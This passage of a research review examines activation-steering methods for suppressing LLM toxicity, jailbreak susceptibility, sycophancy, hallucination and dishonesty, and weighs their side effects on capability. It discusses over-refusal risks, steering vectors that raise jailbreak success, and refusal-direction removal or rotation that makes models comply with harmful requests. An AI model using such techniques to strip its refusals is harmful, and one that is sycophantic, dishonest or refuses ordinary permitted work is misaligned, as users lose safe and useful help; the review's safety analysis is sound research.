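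Suau and colleagues also damped random neurons in another model, MPT 7B. This raised perplexity but left toxicity almost the same. So the drop in toxicity depends on which neurons are damped, but damping neurons at random can account for at least some of the lost fluency.

More recent work uses sparse-autoencoder features. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) subtracted toxicity features from the activations of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the fluency of 250 outputs. GPT-2's toxicity fell almost to zero at high steering strengths, but nearly all its text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Incoherent text contains few insults, so the drop in toxicity is little evidence of success. Gemma kept its usual fluency under the same kind of steering while its toxicity fell to 0.11. The two models differ in both size and type of autoencoder,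 so we can't tell from this experiment which difference preserved Gemma's fluency.

Seven standard benchmarks showed almost none of the damage in GPT-2. At the highest strength, the largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no questions. Goyal and colleagues infer that the model kept its knowledge and only struggled to find replacement words. That may be partly right, but GPT-2 small does little better than guessing on several of these benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't have shown much loss of knowledge.

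Suppressing toxic words could also stop a model from discussing them for good reasons. Goyal and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. When they steered the model only at tokens that activated a toxicity feature, it still explained these subjects and censored or garbled some of the offensive words. They read the answers but didn't score them, so the result is encouraging but doesn't measure over-refusal.

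Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, intervene as late as possible, on the last layer's output just before the model chooses a token. They find k directions to which the probability of toxic tokens is most sensitive, then subtract a fraction β of the state's projection onto all of them:

h → h − β Σ (vᵢ·h)vᵢ

This lowered toxicity by 38% in Mistral 7B and by 34% in a fine-tuned version of it. Singh and colleagues prove that the intervention leaves predictions unchanged whenever the activation h is perpendicular to all the removed directions, because every projection is then zero. But real activations are rarely exactly perpendicular to these directions, so the proof doesn't rule out worse predictions on ordinary text.

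### Capping the Assistant Axis

The best evidence for suppressing harmful output at little or no cost comes from *The Assistant Axis*. Its direction v is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays other characters. Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a harmful character to play, which lowers the projection onto v. The intervention, called activation capping, keeps the projection from falling below a floor τ:

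h → h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v

This formula replaces the max in the ceiling formula with min, so it raises projections below τ to τ and leaves higher ones unchanged.

To set the floor, the researchers recorded projections from 912,000 answers that the models gave as themselves or in character, and compared four percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. The percentiles appear to count down from the Assistant end, because the paper describes the 1st as stricter than the 25th. The chosen floor is close to the Assistant's average projection, so it probably nudges many ordinary answers, although Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, writes that capping leaves most behaviour untouched. Those nudges would usually be small, which may be why they do little harm.

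Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several at once: layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They applied the cap at every token. To measure safety they used 1,100 jailbreak prompts covering 44 kinds of harm. To measure capability they used four tests:

- IFEval, in full
- MMLU-Pro, with a sample of 1,400 questions
- GSM8K, with a sample of 1,000 problems
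- EQ-Bench, with 171 problems that test emotional intelligence

The paper reports that harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no loss of performance. Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%, which matches the rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In that article, harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Some capability scores rose slightly, with GSM8K accuracy going from 81% to 83% in Qwen and the EQ-Bench score from 83.1% to 84.1% in Llama.

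These scores are probably a little too favourable, because the researchers chose the setting using the same tests they report. They varied the floor and the position and number of capped layers, ran the jailbreaks and capability tests on each combination, and picked the best. They then checked the chosen setting on several long conversations, but only to see whether it still prevented harm. If ten settings lower the true score by the same amount, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. A score of 81% on 1,000 GSM8K problems has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a chance error of this size could easily hide a small loss or produce a small apparent gain.

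The researchers also compared settings by adding up the changes on the four tests, which lets a gain on one test cancel a loss on another. Raj's rule is stricter because it is based only on the worst benchmark. Even so, adding up the changes couldn't hide a loss as large as Phi-3 Mini's 47 points on GSM8K. It is reasonable to conclude that any loss from capping is small for these two models on these four tests, but not that there is no loss.

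An appendix to *The Assistant Axis* describes a second cap, along the direction in which the character vectors vary most. This direction is similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer, but capping it prevented fewer harmful responses and appeared to reduce capability more, especially in Qwen. Part of the extra loss came from the faster software used for this experiment, which consistently lowered benchmark scores by 2–3% for reasons unrelated to the cap. The experiment therefore can't show how much more capability is lost by capping this direction than by capping the Assistant Axis.

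None of the four tests measures over-refusal, and a cap that discourages role-play could easily cause a form of it. The same study found that requests for a particular author's voice move the model away from its usual persona. A novelist who asks for a villain's monologue might get a blander one, or a polite refusal, without any drop in the model's capability scores.

The result may not hold outside English either. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared the default state of Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages with the floor calibrated in English. Only the English state was above the floor, so the cap would change the model's ordinary state in the other 30 languages. The change would tend to be largest in languages with the least text online. The researchers did not test the model's capabilities with the cap on, so the size of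 any loss in the 30 languages is unknown.

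## Does suppressing one failure change other behaviours?

A cap on the Assistant Axis could make a model worse at writing villains without changing its exam scores. Exams such as MMLU also wouldn't detect many other side effects, such as asking fewer questions about a vague request, adding more warnings or flattering the user more.

Exam answers can also be harder to change than other behaviour. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1. If the model gave the right letter a probability of 95%, it now gives it 87.5% and still picks it, so the exam score doesn't change. But if the model refused a borderline request half the time, it now refuses 27% of the time.

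### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one behaviour affects others in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests, and tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour they built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, and they kept the vector only if it reliably changed its target behaviour. This left between 47 and 52 vectors per model.

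They ran each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength, which produced about 128,000 answers per model. To avoid measuring incoherent text, they limited the strength so that perplexity under the unsteered model rose by no more than 20%. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

The results form a cross-effect matrix M, where

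M_ij = average slope of behaviour j's score as vector i gets stronger

Row i shows how vector i affects each behaviour. Ong and colleagues multiplied each slope by the range of strengths they used to convert it into a change in score. Because the entries are slopes, suppressing behaviour i should change behaviour j about as much as strengthening behaviour i does, but in the opposite direction.

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, depending on the model. A typical vector changed about 22 other behaviours in Gemma 3 4B and about 33 in the other two models. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and 7% of significant changes exceeded half a point in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 22–23% in the others. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

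Much of this is a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. For instance, a vector that makes answers more elaborate also raises the scores for giving examples and volunteering suggestions. But about half of the significant side effects mostly remain after removing this pattern. In the Gemma models, the safety behaviours depend relatively little on this pattern, so a developer can't check for safety problems just by seeing whether answers have become longer or shorter.

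The overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but one of the researchers, who rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, reached the planned threshold for agreement with the judge on only four.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

One way to predict side effects is to measure the cosine similarity between steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors will have similar effects. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, this method always predicts that steering behaviour A will affect behaviour B as much as steering B affects A.

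Two behaviours often affect each other differently. In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, steering toward one behaviour increased the other, but steering toward the other decreased the first. Any symmetric measure must be wrong about one of the two effects in these pairs, because it predicts the same direction for both. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

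Ong and colleagues tested how well similarity predicted the effects of behaviours left out of the fit. Raw cosine similarity explained 19% of the variance in Qwen but only 6% and 1% in the two Gemma models. The best of several variants reached 23%. The best variant differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects before knowing which variant to use to predict them.

Refusal may be a partial exception. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors with the refusal direction in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. In five of them, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how much the vector changed the success of jailbreaks. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and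 its effect on refusal.

The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. Li and colleagues found the clearest relationship with a jailbreak that makes the model begin its answer with a set sentence, whereas Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests. Li and colleagues' regressions also used few vectors. In the sixth model, Qwen2.5 3B, the correlation was 0.15 with a p-value of 0.696, which implies about nine vectors. High similarity to the refusal direction may be informative about jailbreaks, but low similarity is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

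### Forecasting the side effects

To predict effects that differ by direction, a method has to treat the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. Ong and colleagues do this with 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model:

1. They record activations at the layer where they would steer (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B) and at a later layer (layer 20).
2. They fit a linear map W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
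3. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe r_j to predict the judge's score from the later activations.
4. They compute the forecast for steering vector v_i as (W v_i)·r_j.

The map estimates what the vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j that change contains. A positive forecast means j should increase. The method needs a steering vector only for the behaviour being steered, so it can also forecast changes in behaviours that nobody can steer reliably.

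Ong and colleagues tested the forecasting method on the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that their probes could recognise well. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would have reached about 0.8 to 0.9. For the 10% of effects with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the direction correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

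That comparison makes the method look better than it is. Raw cosine similarity got 66–75% of directions right among its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. The largest tenth of the predicted effects included only 18–23% of the effects that turned out to be largest. A developer who has already measured the effects of other vectors can find the largest changes more reliably by looking at the behaviours that usually change most. Forecasts can help developers decide what to test first, but developers still need to run the tests.

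### Steering against hallucination and bias

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested the side effects of suppressing failures more directly in *SteeringSafety*. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 18 datasets covering hallucination, bias, refusal, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

The researchers compared five steering methods: CAA, DIM, ACE, PCA and LAT. DIM and ACE compute a difference of averages and project it out of the activations, and ACE then restores a typical value. PCA and LAT add a direction along which activations, or differences between them, vary most. The researchers normally rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1.

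They steered against two kinds of hallucination (contradicting the prompt and inventing unsupported facts) and two kinds of bias. They also steered models to stop refusing requests, which makes them more harmful. They didn't try strengthening refusal because earlier work had found that it made models refuse everything, so this experiment doesn't measure the side effects of suppressing harmful output.

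For each intervention, they summarised the changes on all n datasets outside the target as

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring counts improvements as much as losses, so high entanglement isn't always harmful. Average entanglement was below 2 percentage points for reasoning in every case. For social behaviour and moral and political judgement, it was above 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other models. A developer who tested only reasoning would have seen almost no side effects. But the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, so, like MMLU, they can miss damage to longer answers.

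The largest individual changes were much bigger:

- Social behaviour worsened by up to 76 points. This group covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and needlessly prolonging a conversation.
- Accuracy on moral dilemmas fell by up to 26 points when the researchers removed refusal.
- Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25 points to the right in one model and 28 points to the left in another.

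Removing refusal also tended to increase sycophancy, which fits Gao and colleagues' idea that both failures come from over-compliance. The political results are harder to interpret because about two thirds of Llama's answers were invalid, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead. The shift may partly reflect a preference that would rarely appear in the model's answers.

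For hallucination, the side effects were usually larger than the intended effect. Siu and colleagues divide the improvement on the target, as a share of the possible improvement, by entanglement, their measure of side effects. This ratio was below 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, and in four of those it was negative because hallucination got worse. PCA in Llama had the highest ratio, 1.76. Steering against bias had a better ratio in most cases but never achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement.

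Suppressing one failure sometimes caused others. When the researchers steered Llama against contradicting the prompt, it became partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements. This happened even though they applied the steering vector only to prompts that resembled the target.

The side effects also depend on the choice of vector. CAA and PCA both made Llama invent fewer unsupported facts, but PCA made it contradict the prompt less often and CAA made it contradict the prompt more often. So at least some side effects must come from the particular vector and how it is applied, rather than from reducing hallucination itself. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the underlying cause, but they didn't test this.

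### Removing the part that weakens safeguards

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can weaken its safeguards while barely changing its MMLU and TriviaQA scores. In the jailbreak study by Li and colleagues, some steering vectors raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 points, while others lowered it by up to 50.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, tried to remove the harmful part of such vectors. They look for a direction r of length 1, project it out of the steering vector v, and rescale the result to its original length:

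v* = c(v − (r·v)r), with c chosen so that v* is as long as v

To find r, they solve a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise L_safety(r), subject to L_effect(r) ≤ ε and L_refusal(r) ≤ 0

- L_safety measures how much less likely steering with v* makes typical refusal words, such as "cannot", on harmful prompts.
- L_effect is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with v* and with v, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour.
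- L_refusal measures how much more likely v* makes refusal words on harmless prompts.

During training, each constraint has a weight that rises while r violates it and falls once r satisfies it. Safety therefore gets more weight in the optimisation when the intended effect and the results on harmless prompts are within their limits. Finding r takes 90 to 120 minutes on one GPU.

The main tests used vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The attack success rates below are averages over these three vectors and seven scenarios, six of which used a jailbreak. The last column is the share of the original behavioural change that v* retained.

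| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid only 13–45% of the increase in successful attacks. Removing the learned direction, r, undid nearly all of the increase in Llama, and in the Qwen models it made attacks succeed less often than before steering. Steering lost little of its intended effect. Removing r also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci hadn't used to find it. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the strongest steering raised the success rate of one of these attacks by 47.7 points, and removing r reduced that increase to 1.4 points.

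The false refusal rate stayed within 1.5 points of the unsteered model's on ordinary instructions and rose by at most 3.2 points on XSTest. In Llama, however, adding the original vectors had lowered false refusals on XSTest by 2.4 to 5.6 points, and removing r eliminated most of that reduction.

The separation depends on the two constraints. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. For Qwen2.5 7B's power-seeking vector, removing two directions instead of one made attacks slightly less successful but more than halved the intended effect.

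It is also unclear what the repair does. In Qwen2.5 7B, the repaired vector, v*, made most jailbreaks less successful whether the researchers added or subtracted it. If v* no longer affected refusal, the success rate should have stayed near that of the unsteered model. If adding v* pushed the model toward refusal, subtracting it should have made jailbreaks more successful. The vector may instead disrupt the way some jailbreaks work, which would be useful but is not the same as removing a harmful component.

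Changing one behaviour therefore often changes others, and the similarity between directions is a poor guide to these side effects. Developers can remove some of them if they know which behaviour to protect, but they have to repeat the search for each vector, because the learned directions for different behaviours had cosine similarities as low as 0.24. The constraints also protect only the intended effect and the model's willingness to answer harmless requests. A typical vector in the 67-behaviour matrix changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, and protecting more of them at once might weaken the intended effect.

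## How much of the cost comes from the way the intervention is made?

An experimenter can estimate how much of a capability loss comes from the method by using another method to produce the same behavioural change in the same model, then comparing the losses. If one way of making a model less sycophantic lowers its MMLU score by 13 points, and another reduces sycophancy equally but lowers the score by 3, at least 10 of the 13 points came from the first method. The other 3 are only an upper limit on the loss that is unavoidable for that model and task, because a third method might lower the score by even less.

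Few experiments isolate the effect of the intervention method. The closest ones suggest that the method accounts for most of the loss in performance on ordinary tasks, largely because crude methods change activations that needed no correction.

### Leaving the usual range of activations

A common explanation for the damage is that steering produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, which the later layers can't process reliably. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formula in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that a layer's activations normally stay near a small region of activation space, called a manifold, and that the model performs worse the further steering moves them from it.

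For each question they take two matched answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p₊ and p₋, then

preference = log(p₊ / p₋)

utility = log((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

Preference measures which of the two answers is more probable under the model, while utility measures their combined probability, on the assumption that a model that works properly gives both a fairly high probability.

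Steering at strength m adds m times a vector to the activation. Xu and colleagues assume that the share of normal function that survives is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−k)

where m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the usual region, L sets how far it can move before the damage becomes large, and k sets how steeply function then declines. They fit separate values for positive and negative strengths. The two measures become

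preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

with D fitted separately for each. As a simple example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4, k = 1 and α = 1, and let β and b be zero. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Steering at strength 4 therefore changes the behaviour no more than steering at strength 1, but leaves only a quarter as much normal function.

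Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets, using steering vectors and two kinds of weight change. The utility curves explained at least 96% of the variation in every case, and all but one of the preference curves explained at least 92%. These fits are less impressive than they sound because each utility curve has eight adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any smooth curve with a single peak.

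Predicting new data is a harder test. For steering vectors, curves fitted on one set of questions explained at least 96% of the variation in utility on new questions in 17 of 18 cases, and 37% in the remaining case. Preference was harder to predict, and in one case the curve did worse than guessing the average. Some of the curves for weight changes predicted both utility and preference very poorly.

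So utility declines in a regular way as steering vectors get stronger. It is less certain that distance from the usual region causes the decline, because Xu and colleagues infer that distance from the curves and don't measure it. Their definition of utility is also narrow, since a steered model would lose utility by writing an equally good answer in different words.

If this account is right, a method should have smaller side effects, for the same behavioural change, when it keeps activations closer to their usual range or changes fewer of them.

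### Steering three heads instead of the residual stream

Izawa and colleagues tested whether it matters where the intervention is made. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they call "loser". For each trait, they had the models answer under system prompts (standing instructions to the model). They averaged the activations over answers written under prompts that encouraged the trait, and subtracted the average under prompts that discouraged it.

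GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. It agreed with human raters on more than 90% of paired comparisons, but each pair had one high-scoring answer and one low-scoring answer, so agreement on closer cases is probably lower.

Amplifying a trait damaged coherence at lower strengths and more steeply than suppressing it did. In one example, Qwen answered a question about recycling with a system prompt telling it to be funny. Its unsteered answer scored 88 for humour and 78 for coherence. Amplifying humour at strength 1 raised the humour score to 91 but lowered coherence to 46. At strength 2.5, coherence was 0.3 and humour had dropped to 56, because the answer was mostly the word "like". The decay formula predicts this rise and fall in humour.

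The asymmetry also fits the formula's rationale, since suppression moves the model toward ordinary answers and amplification toward rare ones. This helps anyone who only wants to suppress failures, but suppression also damaged coherence once it went beyond removing the trait.

Although coherence fell, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. IFEval scores declined modestly, and only after coherence had started to collapse.

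To find a better place to steer, Izawa and colleagues followed each trait's direction through the layers. It changed abruptly at one attention layer, number 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. They then scored every head in that layer by

contribution = (fᵢWᵢ) · f

where fᵢ is the trait's vector at the output of head i, Wᵢ is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream, and f is the trait's vector for the whole attention layer. Three heads stood out in each model, and they were the same three for every trait, except that hallucination in Qwen involved a different three in layer 19.

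Izawa and colleagues compared steering in five places, using at least 11 strengths for each. For each place, they found the strongest effect at a given level of coherence, then averaged this over coherence scores from 80 to the highest that all five could reach. Like Raj's budgets, this compares effects at a fixed cost. The table gives the paper's lower estimates for suppressing the three safety-related traits. A higher score means more complete suppression.

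| Where the vector was subtracted | Qwen: evil | Qwen: sycophancy | Qwen: hallucination | Llama: evil | Llama: sycophancy | Llama: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, after the feed-forward block | 98.6 | 73.2 | 33.6 | 42.5 | 42.2 | 13.7 |
| Residual stream, after attention | 97.6 | 83.8 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 | 41.8 |
| Output of the attention layer | 99.9 | 80.6 | 37.1 | 84.7 | 58.2 | 47.2 |
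| Three heads | 100.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| Three heads plus heads with the opposite effect | 99.8 | 89.9 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 68.9 | 71.3 |

Three-head steering suppressed all six traits more than the other methods did in both models. Its advantage was small for evil in Qwen, where every method nearly eliminated the trait, and very large for hallucination in Llama.

The advantage of steering three heads was less consistent for amplification. On the paper's upper estimates, which cover both directions, steering three heads worked better in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Steering the residual stream after attention worked better in the other three Llama comparisons, which all involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Amplifying these traits through the residual stream also sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did.

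The place itself may not explain the advantage. Adding αfᵢ to the output of each chosen head changes the residual stream by

α Σ fᵢWᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen heads. This is the same vector for every input. An experimenter could get an identical result by adding that vector to the residual stream directly after attention, without touching the heads. What differs between these two rows of the table is therefore the direction of the vector. Izawa and colleagues suspect that vectors from the residual stream include material unrelated to the trait, and this could still be right. But the remedy would be a cleaner vector, which might also come from some other procedure.

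Zeroing the heads is a different intervention, because it removes everything they contribute. Izawa and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring heads in Qwen layer by layer while a system prompt encouraged each trait. Trait scores fell sharply, but not when they zeroed random heads. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and IFEval scores did not drop when they zeroed the heads in layer 20.

These scores probably miss some side effects. The same heads contribute to evil, sycophancy, humour and passion, so removing them to stop sycophancy could also leave the model unable to tell a joke when asked, which none of the three capability measures would detect. The heads may also be harder to isolate in bigger models, since Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B.

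### Steering only the tokens that need it

Another way to reduce side effects is to leave ordinary activations alone, as capping on the Assistant Axis does when a projection is already above its floor. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares uniform addition with two methods that act on only some tokens. The experimenters gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts telling them to hide their own mistakes or be cold toward distressed users, then used steering to try to restore honesty or compassion.

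For each trait, they trained a classifier on activations from 50 scenarios. It supplied a direction v of length 1 and a boundary τ between good and bad behaviour. If ρ = v·h is the projection of a token's activation, the methods are:

- Uniform addition: h → h + αdv for every token, where d is the gap between the average projections of good and bad responses
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): h → h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < τ
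- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): h → h + 2α(τ − ρ)v if ρ < τ

StTP moves every token below the boundary to the same target s, which is α standard deviations above the average for good responses. StMP moves a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, and with α = 1 it reflects the token to the other side.

StTP moves borderline tokens much further than StMP does. With τ = 0, s = 4 and α = 1 for StMP, a token with a projection of −2 moves by 6 under StTP and by 4 under StMP. A token at −0.1, just below τ, moves by 4.1 under StTP but by only 0.2 under StMP.

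The table shows honesty results for Llama. The first two columns are judge scores under the dishonest system prompt. MASK is a separate benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MASK honesty | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform addition | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
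| StMP | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

StMP lowered the MMLU score by about 3 points and uniform addition lowered it by about 13, but StMP also restored less honesty (first column). The experimenters chose each setting to maximise the trait while keeping coherence within 10% of normal, so the two methods didn't necessarily have equally strong effects. Some of the difference in MMLU loss could be because StMP was the weaker intervention.

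On MASK, however, the effects are nearly equal. StMP raised the score by 21.9 points and uniform addition by 23.5. If we measure the effect by MASK, switching from uniform addition to StMP removed about three quarters of the MMLU loss.

In Qwen, steering toward compassion with StMP restored more compassion than uniform addition (78 against 71) and lowered the MMLU score less, keeping it within about 2.5 points of normal. Because StMP did better on both measures, this comparison needs no matching. In Llama, uniform addition scored 78 on compassion and lost about 7 MMLU points, StTP scored 75 and lost about 4, and StMP scored 71 and lost about 0.1.

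The experimenters later tried the same methods against a system prompt that told Llama to be abusive. Uniform addition and StTP restored similar levels of civility, scoring 85 and 83. But on ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the uniformly steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, compared with 44–51% for StTP. A score of 50% would mean no loss in quality. The experimenters measured civility and answer quality at slightly different layers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

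StTP's 16-point loss came from ordinary tokens on the wrong side of Llama's honesty boundary. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest answers in role-played scenarios, and nothing in its training ensured that exam questions would fall on the honest side. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, so StTP moved the misplaced tokens a long way, while StMP moved the borderline ones much less. With the same coefficient of 36, StTP lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, which supports the experimenters' view that Llama's boundary caused the larger loss.

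These benefits apply mainly to inputs that don't need correcting. Under the dishonest system prompt, where the model did need correcting, coherence was 87 to 89 with all three methods, compared with 95 for a model told to be honest. Under the cold system prompt, though, StMP preserved coherence better than uniform addition (95 against 87). It also produced the least repetition in long conversations. But the MMLU scores come from ordinary questions, so they don't measure how well the model reasons while StMP is correcting it.

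The choice of which tokens to steer affects the benefit as well as the cost. When the experimenters steered only the answer tokens, not the prompt, Llama's honesty scores fell to between 38 and 42 for all three methods. Much of the original effect therefore came from changing how the model represented its instructions.

### Rotating activations instead of adding to them

Adding a steering vector can weaken information unrelated to the target behaviour. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer and feed-forward block, and when the added vector is long, this rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream.

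Suppose the residual stream vector has length 10, with a part of length 6 in the plane where we want to steer and a perpendicular part of length 8 that holds everything else. Steering by addition increases the first part to 15. The total length becomes √(15² + 8²) = 17, and scaling it back to 10 shrinks everything else from 8 to 4.7.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, avoid this by rotating the activation within the plane:

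h → h − h_P + |h_P|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Here h_P is the part of h in the plane, |h_P| is its length, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the example, the part in the plane would turn to the angle θ but keep its length of 6, and the rest would keep its length of 8. For b₁, Vu and Nguyen use a refusal direction, computed as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They get b₂ from the way this direction varies between layers. An adaptive version rotates an activation only if its projection on b₁ is positive.

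The adaptive version was tested on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 10-degree steps around the circle. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back. Accuracy on small versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, mostly stayed close to normal at every angle, and sometimes rose.

Qwen2.5 3B was the exception, and its scores fell on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Part of the loss on GSM8K came from formatting, because the model often reached the right number but didn't write it in the format the stricter scoring program required. Vu and Nguyen attribute the wider drop to other features that share the plane with refusal, and suggest that smaller models have more of this overlap.

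Without the adaptive condition, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text. Llama 3.2 3B replied to English prompts with refusal phrases in various languages, and Qwen2.5 3B did so mainly in Chinese. Models of 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every rotation angle. Rotation preserves an activation's length but can turn it to a direction that was rare in training, so the model may still not work normally.

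It is hard to tell how much of the good result comes from rotation. Harmless requests tend to have a negative projection on the refusal direction, so the adaptive version may leave many benchmark tokens untouched. Ordinary addition might protect them just as well if it were applied under a similar condition. The benchmark results compare each rotated model only with the unsteered one, so they show that rotation can lower scores only slightly, but not that addition would lower them more for the same change in refusals. With 100 questions per benchmark, the standard error of a score of 80% is about 4 points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

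### Building the condition into the steering vector

A null-space constraint is a way to make the steering vector itself shrink to zero on harmless prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h → h + λΔh

Δ is a matrix, chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They compute it in three steps:

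1. They record activations at the last token of many harmless prompts.
2. They find the directions in which these activations have no component. Together these directions form the null space, and a matrix P projects any activation onto it.
3. They set Δ = MP and choose M to minimise ‖MPH − R‖ + α‖MP‖, where the columns of H are activations from harmful prompts and every column of R is r. The second term discourages large entries that would only fit noise.

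In a simplified example, activations have three coordinates, and the third is 0 for every harmless prompt in the sample and 2 for a typical harmful one. The matrix can then use only the third coordinate, adding half its value times the refusal vector r. This adds all of r for a typical harmful prompt and none of it for the harmless prompts in the sample. But an unusual harmless prompt whose third coordinate is 1 gets half of r, and the model may refuse it.

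The guarantee therefore covers only prompts that resemble the sample. Even for those prompts, it is usually approximate, because a large and varied sample tends to have at least a small component in every direction, which leaves no exact null space. The sample also contains only the last token of each prompt, so the constraint doesn't directly protect the tokens of a long answer.

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse more jailbreaks than other steering methods did, and that it largely preserved the models' general abilities, which the other methods reduced. If one method does better on both refusals and abilities, the methods can be compared without matching them first, as with StMP and compassion in Qwen. But a later comparison was less favourable to AlphaSteer.

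That comparison comes from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. Their method puts a gate on any existing way of steering:

h → (1 − g)h + gT(h)

T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, and a classifier in each layer sets g to the probability that the token comes from text showing the unwanted behaviour. If g is 0.05, the token receives 5% of the usual change. Unlike the classifier that caused StTP's problem, this one trains on both the unwanted text and a control set that steering should leave alone. Including exam questions in the control set might have prevented much of the MMLU loss in Llama.

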